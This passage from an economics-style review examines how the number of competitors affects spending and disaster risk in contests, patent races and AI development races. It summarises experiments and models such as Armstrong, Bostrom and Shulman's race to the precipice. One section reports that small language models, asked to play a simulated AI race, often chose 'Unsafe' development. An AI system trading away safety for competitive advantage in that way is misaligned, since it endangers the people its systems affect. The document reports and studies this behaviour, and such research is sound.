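where v₁ is the highest value and v₂ is the second highest. In other equilibria, C competes as well, but the total is then slightly lower, at 36.2 to 37.5.

If A, the strongest firm, is removed, B and C are equal firms competing for a market worth 50 to each of them, and average total spending rises from 37.5 to 50. This is the exclusion principle, from Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993). *Rigging the lobbying process* shows that a politician who collects contributions from lobbyists and grants a favour to one of them can sometimes collect more by shutting out the lobbyists who value the favour most. Gale and Stegeman explain that a very strong competitor discourages the rest, who may fight harder without it.

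Removing A raises total spending only if the remaining firms are well matched. If the market were worth only 40 to C, B and C would spend 36 without A, slightly less than the 37.5 that A and B spend.

In the example, if A enters a market where B and C already compete, total spending falls from 50 to at most 37.5. If A's advantage is low cost, these figures measure capability rather than money. The fall in money is larger, from 50 to 25, because A pays half as much per unit. If A and B are already competing and a firm with a value of 40 enters, it spends nothing and the total stays at 37.5. If the entrant's value is 80, the total rises to 72, because A now faces a rival nearly as strong as itself.

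In a lottery contest, by contrast, removing A lowers total effort, from 40 to 25 with the same three values and r = 1. Fang proved that this holds in general. In this example the lottery also produces more total effort than the all-pay auction (40 against 37.5), even though the auction always produces more when the firms are equal. In the auction, the strongest firm is certain to win if it spends enough, so B and C give up easily, whereas in the lottery any spending gives them some chance of winning.

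Che and Gale showed in 1998 that a cap on each contestant's spending can raise total spending in an all-pay auction with two contestants. If A and B, with values of 100 and 50, may each spend no more than 24, both spend exactly 24 and each wins half of the time, so the total is 48 instead of 37.5. B competes every time because the cap prevents A from outbidding it. According to Fang, a cap never has this effect in a lottery contest. A limit on how much computing power each developer may use could therefore increase total investment in principle, but only if the market is very decisive.

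Gale and Stegeman object that the exclusion principle depends on giving the prize to the highest bidder. Whoever awards the prize could instead require the strongest contestant to win by a set margin, and otherwise give it to the best of the others. Suppose A values the prize at 100, its rival values it at 50, and the required margin is just under 50. A then adds the margin to what it would otherwise have spent, and expected total spending rises from 37.5 to nearly 87.5. Under this rule, excluding the strongest contestant never raises expected total spending. A government awarding a large contract could announce such a rule, but no one in a consumer market could, so the exclusion principle is a better guide when buyers simply choose the most capable product.

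### Two answers from patent races

Luck also helps decide who wins a patent race. Adding a rival raises each firm's investment in one classic model of such races and lowers it in another.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that a firm pays a lump sum x at the start and thereby buys a chance h(x) per year of making the discovery. Write a for the combined yearly chance of all its rivals, V for the value of the prize when a firm wins it, and ρ for the interest rate. The firm's expected profit is

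V · h / (a + h + ρ) − x

If ρ is close to zero, V is multiplied by h/(a + h), the firm's share of the total, and the race becomes a lottery contest. Loury found that with two or more firms, each invests less as rivals are added, as equal firms do in a share contest with r = 1.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market structure and innovation*, pointed out that this conclusion depends on how firms pay for research. They treated x as a running cost that each firm pays every year until someone makes the discovery, in addition to a fixed cost F at the start. Expected profit is then

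(V · h − x) / (a + h + ρ) − F

and each firm invests more when it has more rivals.

An example with the same research technology in both models shows the difference. Let the prize be 100, ignore interest and fixed costs, and suppose that investing x gives a yearly chance of 0.1 · √x. In Loury's model each firm then pays 100(n − 1)/(2n²) at the start. In Lee and Wilde's model it pays 100(n − 1)²/(2n − 1)² a year:

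| Number of firms | Loury: lump sum per firm | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending per firm | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.4 years | 11.1 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1 year | 16 | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 8 | 0.7 years | 19.8 | 0.45 years |

If a firm pays for research in a lump sum, another rival reduces the chance that the money pays off but leaves the cost of extra research unchanged. If it pays a running cost, a faster rival also shortens the time the firm has to pay. A firm with slow rivals can take its time because it will probably win eventually, but waiting becomes more dangerous when its rivals speed up.

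The disagreement is smaller than it looks if one counts all the money a firm spends during the race. In the Lee and Wilde example, a firm spends 16.7 on average when there are two firms, 13.3 when there are three and 8.9 when there are five. With more rivals, each firm spends at a higher rate but for a shorter time, so it spends less overall. Total spending across all firms rises from 33.3 to 40 and then 44.4, much as it does in a share contest. For an AI developer, a one-off training run resembles Loury's lump sum, while salaries and rented chips resemble a running cost. Yearly budgets could therefore rise as rivals enter, even if each developer spends less on reaching a given goal.

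In both models, the discovery comes earlier when there are more firms. Loury's result requires that when one firm invests a little more, the others cut back only a little in response. He also concluded that too many firms enter and that each invests too much because it ignores how its own research lowers its rivals' chances. Like Chung's finding of excessive effort, these conclusions leave out what customers gain.

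In both models, a firm's chance of success this year depends only on its current investment or on what it paid at the start, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* examines races in which earlier research counts. A follower that cannot jump ahead of the leader then drops out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Another firm that starts slightly behind may therefore add neither spending nor speed, much like the weak entrant in the all-pay auction. If a follower can leapfrog the leader with a new method, it stays in the race and the leader has to keep investing.

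## What happens in experiments when contestants are added?

When equal firms compete in a share or lottery contest, theory predicts that each firm spends less as rivals enter, but total spending rises. Experimenters test this by paying people to compete for a prize. They can change only the number of contestants, keeping the prize and each person's budget the same.

### Group size

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) reports an experiment in which people played a lottery contest in groups of two, four or nine. Each participant had 1,200 units of experimental money, chose how much of it to spend on a chance of winning 1,000, and kept the rest. Each person played repeatedly in only one group size.

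Group size had little effect on how much the average participant spent. The groups of nine together spent almost three times the value of the prize, or about 330 per person. The table's last column uses 330 per person for every group size, so its totals for groups of two and four are approximate.

| People in the group | Predicted spending per person | Predicted total | Total at 330 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
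| 2 | 250 | 500 | 660 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 1,320 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 889 | 2,970 |

Total spending rose with group size, as predicted, but much more steeply, because individual spending hardly fell. People in pairs spent perhaps a third more than predicted, and people in groups of nine spent more than three times as much as predicted. The average participant in a group of nine spent 330 for a one-in-nine chance of winning 1,000, though that chance is worth only 111. If eight rivals spend a total of about 2,600, the first unit a ninth person spends adds only about 0.38 to that person's expected winnings, so that person would do best to spend nothing.

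Lim and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose imprecisely. A participant spends x with a probability proportional to e^(λu(x)), where u(x) is the expected payoff from spending x and λ measures how precisely the participant chooses. If λ is zero, every amount from 0 to 1,200 is equally likely and average spending is 600 in a group of any size. As λ grows, spending approaches the Nash equilibrium. In between, larger groups overspend by more, partly because their members can overspend by more than they can underspend. Someone who ought to spend 99 can underspend by at most 99 but overspend by up to 1,101.

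Choices were also less precise in larger groups, according to the estimates. From round to round, participants in small groups tended to change their spending in the direction that would have earned them more, while in large groups a change was as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. One plausible reason is that a participant who wins about one round in nine learns little from any single result.

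Three earlier experiments, which Lim and colleagues summarise, came closer to the prediction for individual spending. Anderson and Stafford (2003) asked each participant what they would spend in six settings that differed in the number of players and their costs. Participants generally spent less against more opponents, although average spending was higher with five players than with two or four. With equal costs, theory predicts that each player will spend 36% less in a five-player contest than in a two-player contest.

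Sheremeta (2011) compared one contest among four people with two separate contests between pairs, each for half of the prize. In theory, each person spends 18.75% of the prize in the larger contest and 25% of the half-prize in the smaller ones, and participants did spend a smaller fraction in the larger contest. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) let people choose between competing and being paid to stay out. Individual spending generally fell when more people entered.

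Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. People who answer for six settings at once can see that the number of rivals is changing and may adjust their answers because of it. People who choose to enter a contest may also differ from those who stay out. The comparison by Lim and colleagues avoids both problems. However, their participants had more money than the prize was worth. Earlier experiments found that people spend less when their budget is smaller than the prize, so the groups of nine might have overspent by less with tighter budgets.

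*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, by List, van Soest and colleagues, predicts that in tournaments partly decided by luck, effort rises with the number of contestants if good luck is common and falls if it is rare. Suppose that the contestant with the highest sum of effort and luck wins, and that luck is a number z between 0 and 1. If high numbers are more likely, with a probability density of 2z, a little extra effort adds 20% more to the chance of winning with three contestants than with two. If low numbers are more likely, with a density of 2(1 − z), it adds 20% less. If all numbers are equally likely, the third contestant does not change the benefit of extra effort. An experiment with one kind of luck may therefore be a poor guide to a market with another.

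### Winner-take-all or proportional payment

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, kept the number of contestants at two and varied how the prize was awarded. The prize of 100 went to the better performer, went to the winner of a lottery in which performance determined the chances, or was split in proportion to performance. Performance was effort multiplied by a random number, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in one version and from 0 to 2 in the other. An effort of e cost e²/100.

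| Payment rule | Predicted effort, less luck | Predicted effort, more luck | Predicted total cost, less luck | Predicted total cost, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer wins | 70.7 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Lottery | 34.6 | 31.1 | 24 | 19 |
| Proportional | 34.6 | 31.1 | 24 | 19 |

As predicted, participants put in the most effort when the better performer won everything. They typically put in more effort than predicted under both the lottery and the proportional rule. Although the predictions for these two rules are identical, participants put in more effort under the lottery and earned higher and more equal payoffs under the proportional rule.

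Cason and colleagues separately measured each participant's risk aversion and liking for winning. People who liked winning put in more effort under all three rules, and risk-averse people put in less, but both traits mattered less when the prize was shared. This fits the idea that a lottery offers the pleasure of winning on top of the money, while a proportional prize has no single winner.

Lim and colleagues used a lottery, so their groups may have overspent more than firms dividing a market would. The 2020 experiment used only pairs, so it does not show whether the gap between the two rules widens as a group grows. The ranking of the rules is also unsettled. Dickson and colleagues say that earlier experiments comparing share and winner-take-all contests seem to contradict each other. In their model, either kind of contest can lead to overspending while the other leads to underspending,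 depending on how contestants value the prize.

Payment rules also affect who takes part. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared a winner-take-all tournament with a contest that divided the same prize in proportion to each contestant's share of total achievement. The proportional prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement, because strong rivals discouraged weaker contestants less and the stronger contestants performed about as well under both rules. This agrees with the theory, in which weak firms give up easily in an all-pay auction.

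Together, the two experiments suggest that proportional payment lowers effort per person when equal contestants have to take part, but can raise total achievement when unequal contestants may stay out. Sharing a market could therefore bring in more AI developers while giving each less reason to spend heavily. But the 2010 result is about achievement, and a contest can produce more achievement without more spending if it draws in people who would otherwise have done nothing.

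### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice about safety. The 340 people who completed their online experiment each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each player earned 1 for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

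A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know in advance when it would end. At the end, the player who had moved further received 100, or each received 50 if they had tied. A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in any round risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who ended behind kept all earnings, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

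These rules make taking a small risk very profitable. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe receive 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins and receives 110.4, while the other receives 8.6. Even under the highest cap, the winner has only a 10% chance of losing the 110.4.

Participants chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions after the first round under the 10% cap, and in 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. The researchers' planned comparison of the two higher caps showed no difference. They added the 10% cap after seeing the earlier results. Risk aversion, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

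Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main version of this model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time under the three caps. Participants were far less sensitive to the risk. The model matches them best when its players only slightly favour the strategies that earn more, so imprecise choice seems to matter here as it did in the lottery contest.

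The opponent's last choice was the best predictor of a participant's next choice. For players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. After both had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to choose it.

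The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the work's title suggests. The link is barely significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead associate a longer lead with slightly more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these exploratory analyses do not isolate cause and effect.

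The payment rule could also explain any effect of falling behind. A player who expects to lose has no setback to fear and earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe, so they would choose it even with no hope of catching up. In a real market, however, a disaster could still destroy a company with a small share.

The experiment also had no condition with one or three developers, so it shows how people respond to one rival but not whether more rivals lead to more danger. It is also closer to a winner-take-all race than to competition for market share, because the final prize of 100 is much larger than the earnings from the rounds.

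### Language models in larger races

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models and extended it to three, four and five companies. In the larger races, the companies divide 4 units each round in proportion to their speed, which is 1 for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe. Choosing Safe costs a company 1 unit. Each round is therefore a small share contest with r = 1, although the leader at the end still takes the prize of 100. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each played ten races at each combination of group size and risk cap. The table gives each model's rate of Unsafe choices and what a company earns in a round if all make the same choice.

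| Companies | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe choices | Earnings if all choose Safe | Earnings if all choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 50% to 58% of the time in races between two companies, depending on the cap, and about 30 percentage points more often in races between three. These races were not matched, because a larger race also changed the earnings in each round and the length of the instructions, and Pham and colleagues decline to treat the differences as an effect of group size. For example, when every company chooses Safe in a round, each loses money in a five-company race but earns 1 in a two-company race.

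The effect of position was also inconsistent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading or tied and 50% when last. The reversal may occur because choosing Unsafe helps a company move ahead, so companies that were already taking risks are more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position. As in the experiment with people, a company that finished behind bore no risk.

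Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while the largest difference between group sizes in the table is less than 11 points. In a separate test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Some models may therefore make choices that look sensible without following the game.

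Language models are also a poor substitute for human participants. Pham and colleagues compared seven models with people in races between two companies. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose it 56% of the time. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human group.

### From participants to firms

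Laboratory contests allow cleaner comparisons of payment rules and group sizes than any market does, because an experimenter can change one at a time. The results cast doubt on the assumption that contestants calculate their best responses exactly. Company managers facing many rivals could make the same kind of mistake, and they too may like winning for its own sake.

Companies, however, differ from laboratory participants in ways that affect the size of the results. The members of the nine-person groups spent money that the experimenters had given them, and on average each had about 870 of the original 1,200 left, plus any winnings. A company that repeatedly spent three times what it could expect to earn would run out of money unless investors kept covering its losses. Some rivals would then leave, and total spending would probably fall towards the predicted level. How long that takes depends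 on the investors' patience, which the experiments do not measure.

The two-person race took about 20 minutes, including instructions, and the bonus was at most £5. Players had no employees or reputation to protect and no time to study a rival's product. These differences could make real companies more or less careful, so the percentage of Unsafe choices is weak evidence of how often a company would take unsafe shortcuts.

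The biggest gap is that neither race experiment can show how an extra firm affects a hazard that all firms share. In both, a setback from a player's Unsafe choices destroys only that player's earnings. To measure the effect, an experiment would have to divide the prize according to progress, make a setback hit every player, and change the number of players without changing what a Safe round pays.

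## Why do race models find that more teams raise disaster risk?

Many of the theoretical models that examine how an extra rival changes a shared danger build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking less care. If the winner causes a disaster, every team suffers equally. Adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely.

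### A race that the highest score wins

Each of the n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

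The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. At μ = 1, a team that drops all safety precautions gains an advantage equal to the largest possible difference in capability between two teams. At μ = 10, the advantage is only a tenth of that difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

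In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all the teams choose the same safety level and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε · es/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its chance of causing a disaster is now higher by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

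es/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(en)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and there is no danger. With e = 1, the formulas give:

| Number of teams | Safety at μ = 1 | Chance of disaster at μ = 1 | Chance of disaster at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. But the risk of disaster that a team adds by cutting corners falls as more teams join, because its carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. With ten teams, each wins a tenth of the time. The rest of the time its precautions make no difference, so it has little reason to take them.

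In this case, the risk depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity, for example by building trust or sharing discoveries.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it compares x with a threshold:

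K = e(n − 1) + 1

A team with a capability of at least K chooses complete safety, and a team below K chooses s = x/K. A more capable team always has a higher score under this rule, so the most capable team wins. The chance of disaster is

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)K), if μ is below K

K^n / ((n + 1)μ^n), if μ is at least K

If every team knows every capability, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The runner-up would then earn about s − Δ, while losing would give it (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. The chance of disaster is

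1 − μ / (e(n + 1)), if μ is below e

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n), if μ is at least e

The average gap between the two best teams is μ/(n + 1). It shrinks as teams are added, and a leader with a close rival takes less care.

For e = 0.5, the chance of disaster in each case is:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
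|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams never lowers the risk when teams know no one's capability or everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, five teams are more dangerous than two at μ = 1 but less dangerous at μ = 6.

At μ = 6, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. Each team is therefore more likely to take risks in the larger race, but the most capable team wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is below the threshold. This happens with probability (1/4)², or 6.3%, with two teams and (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, with five. Even then, the best of five teams is usually closer to the threshold than the best of two, so its average chance of causing a disaster is 1/6 instead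 of 1/3. The overall risk of disaster is therefore 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. At μ = 1, every team is below the threshold in both races, so the higher threshold in the race of five makes every team less careful.

Adding teams lowers risk only in a narrow range of cases. With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is only about 5%. Risk also eventually rises again as teams are added. At μ = 6 it is lowest with five teams, but it is 8% with eleven and 46% with twenty, because the threshold keeps rising. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

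### When one team can be far ahead

In *Racing to the precipice*, the published version of the report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) recommend acting on the results only if they persist in more realistic models. Two changes to the model show that the effect of extra teams depends heavily on the model's details.

The original model puts a ceiling, μ, on capability. As teams are added, more of them end up just below the ceiling, and the average gap between the best two shrinks. If capability instead has no ceiling and follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the average gap between the best two teams is m, however many teams there are.

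If capabilities follow an exponential distribution and the teams know nothing about them, extra teams do not raise the risk. Lowering safety by ε adds ε/(mn) to a team's chance of winning, so as teams are added, the benefit of cutting corners falls as fast as the cost. Each team chooses a safety of m/e. If e = 1 and m = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with either two or twenty teams. When the teams know all the capabilities, it is 57% in both cases. If very large leads are more common than in an exponential distribution, extra teams can lower the risk.

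More teams therefore raise risk in these two cases because they put more developers close to the leader. The original model suits a field where the leading developers stay close together however many developers compete. The exponential version fits better if each new developer adds another chance of a breakthrough that leaves the rest far behind.

The original model also makes the team with the highest score certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give it only a better chance. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

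exp(d · k₁) / (exp(d · k₁) + exp(d · k₂))

where d is the decisiveness of the race. Here decisiveness applies to the difference between the scores, whereas in Tullock's formula it applies to the ratio of efforts. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

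The same formula can describe a race among n teams. If they all have the same capability, each chooses a safety of

s = n / (e · d · (n − 1))

or 1 if this is larger. With e = 1 and d = 2, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams, 25% with three and 37.5% with five, and it never exceeds 50%. Extra teams still add danger, but less each time. In the original model, by contrast, disaster becomes almost certain as the number of teams grows.

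### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, a team's capability does not depend on how many other teams there are. But when companies merge or split up, their resources change too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

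Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation, the division of an industry among more firms, shifts more of the industry's fixed resources towards speed. This raises both total speed and the risk that AGI leads to a catastrophe once someone builds it.

A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows how more teams can raise the risk. Suppose n firms split 100 units of resources equally, and each divides its part between speed and safety. Each firm's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of total spending on speed. The probability that the AGI is safe equals the winner's safety spending divided by 100. A firm earns 1 if it wins with a safe AGI and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each firm puts (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources into speed.

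| Number of firms | Total spending on speed | Safety spending per firm | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if each firm has 50 units of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 33 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 44 | 11 | 89% | 72% |
| 10 | 47 | 5 | 95% | 74% |

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk partly because each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, and partly because the winner has a smaller safety budget and its rivals' safety spending does not make its system safer. If each new firm brings 50 units of its own, the winner's safety budget shrinks much less and the risk rises far more slowly. The result for a fixed pool is therefore a better guide to mergers and break-ups than to a newcomer that buys its own chips. Publishing safety research would also weaken the effect, because the winner could use what its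 rivals had learned. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and examines the actual size of such effects.

### Why firms race for something that is bad for them

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. Each firm has a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this. With more, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

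Suppose a firm would gain 100 from being first and lose 40 in a disaster, so the prize-to-survival ratio is 2.5. If AGI would cause a disaster with probability 75%, the expected value of reaching it first is 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 40, or −5. If an equally careless rival gets there first, the firm's expected value is −30. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody will, it would rather be first. At this ratio, being first has a negative expected value when the chance of disaster is above 71%. At a ratio of 0.25, the threshold is only 20%. Because fragmentation raises the chance of disaster, having enough firms can push it past this threshold.

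In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt the firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win. The economists think this helps explain why some AI company leaders warn about the dangers and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars. A rule that binds everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. Such warnings don't prove that a particular company is investing because of that pressure, since a company that expected a large profit from AGI could also make them sincerely.

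Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Impatience plausibly explains the reversal. When AGI is worth having, firms hurry partly to get it sooner, and they have less need to hurry when extra resources already bring it close. When AGI is not worth having, firms hold back partly to delay it, and they have less reason to hold back if it will arrive soon anyway.

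These results led Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to several conclusions about policy, although they say only that the measures can help in some environments:

- Limits on computing power or other resources do not always make AI safer. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.
- A firm that convincingly commits itself to moving slowly and investing in safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.
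- A government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

The government project adds a competitor but may still lower the risk, so an entrant's effect depends on how careful it is as well as on how it changes the number of firms. The 2013 model cannot include an unusually cautious entrant, because all its teams have the same enmity and follow the same rule.

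### One winner and one prize

Both models assume that a single team wins, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and that being first is worth a great deal. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a work on coordination failures, questions the first assumption. Several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, and espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology might prevent any of them from keeping it to itself.

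The 2013 model can partly allow for this through enmity, e, which is lower if the runner-up can still build a valuable business, because losing is then less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a deliberate way to lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, which makes winning less attractive compared with losing. If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away 60% reduces the effective enmity by 60%. When the firms don't know their capabilities, five firms with this clause are as careful as two without it.

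A clause also becomes more attractive to firms when there are more of them. Suppose e = 0.5, μ = 2 and each firm expects everyone's capability to become public. Without a clause, the chance of a safe outcome is 77% with two firms and 55% with five, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58 with two firms and 0.33 with five. If every firm promises to donate the whole prize, none has a reason to cut corners, and each firm's payoff is the value it places on the donations. Two firms would accept the clause only if that value were at least 0.58, but five would accept it at 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 that a rival's success is worth to them.

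Bova and colleagues propose that the clause apply only if every competitor has signed. Each additional firm therefore gives the others more reason to sign, but it could also cancel the agreement by refusing to sign.

Assuming that only the winner's system matters probably understates the danger. In the two-state model, Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser affect the chance of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect grows relative to the winner's, because safety then benefits both states and each relies partly on the other to provide it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers imitate whichever strategies do well. Its main results stay the same when the participants share the damage from a setback. In this model, regulation becomes necessary over a wider range of development speeds and disaster risks when there are many teams instead of two.

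### A market in place of a finish line

Evidence that competition makes developers less careful does not show that they are competing for a single prize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Losing some customers is a much smaller loss than finishing second is for a team with an enmity of 1. How rivals compete can even reverse the effect of entry. Polborn (2025), one of the economists who wrote the 2026 AGI model, had earlier found that the danger in a different contest came from having at least two competitors, but that further players made everyone less reckless.

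*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously instead of racing for one prize. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the more advanced technology endangers both firms until development stops. Each firm can stop permanently at any time, and the other sees this at once. Suppose both firms are at the same level, and one considers developing a little further while its rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond the level at which the percentage gain in profit from doing this no longer exceeds the hazard. They note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

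For example, suppose that each firm's profit is its share of a fixed market, that share is proportional to exp(0.1 × years of development), and that the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. With n equally advanced firms, another year of development raises a firm's profit by about 10% × (1 − 1/n). Two firms therefore stop by year 5, when the hazard reaches 5%, five firms stop by year 8, and any number of firms stop by year 10. The chance of a disaster before they stop is at most 12% with two firms, 27% with five and 39% with any number. More rivals can still raise the risk, but it stays below certainty here because the firms can see each other stop and there is no finish line.

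That limit depends on firms having good information about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but slowing down to wait for safety research is. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Hiding new capabilities until release makes slowing down harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

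Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Firms that observe each other over time can also stop when their rivals stop. The effect of an extra competitor may therefore depend less on the pressure it adds than on whether the others can see what it is doing.

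## Does risk still rise with entry when rivals share the market?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a case that most race models leave out, in which every firm sells its own product and any firm's system can cause the disaster. In this model, a second developer's entry creates the danger, while further entry usually reduces it.

### A shared threshold and a divided market

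Each of n firms decides how loosely to restrict its technology. For an AI developer, looseness (x) measures what the system may do independently, on a scale from zero to some maximum. A looser system is a stronger product, and firm i's share of the market is

x_i^r / Σ_j x_j^r

This is Tullock's formula with looseness in place of money, so the decisiveness r now measures how strongly buyers reward looser systems.

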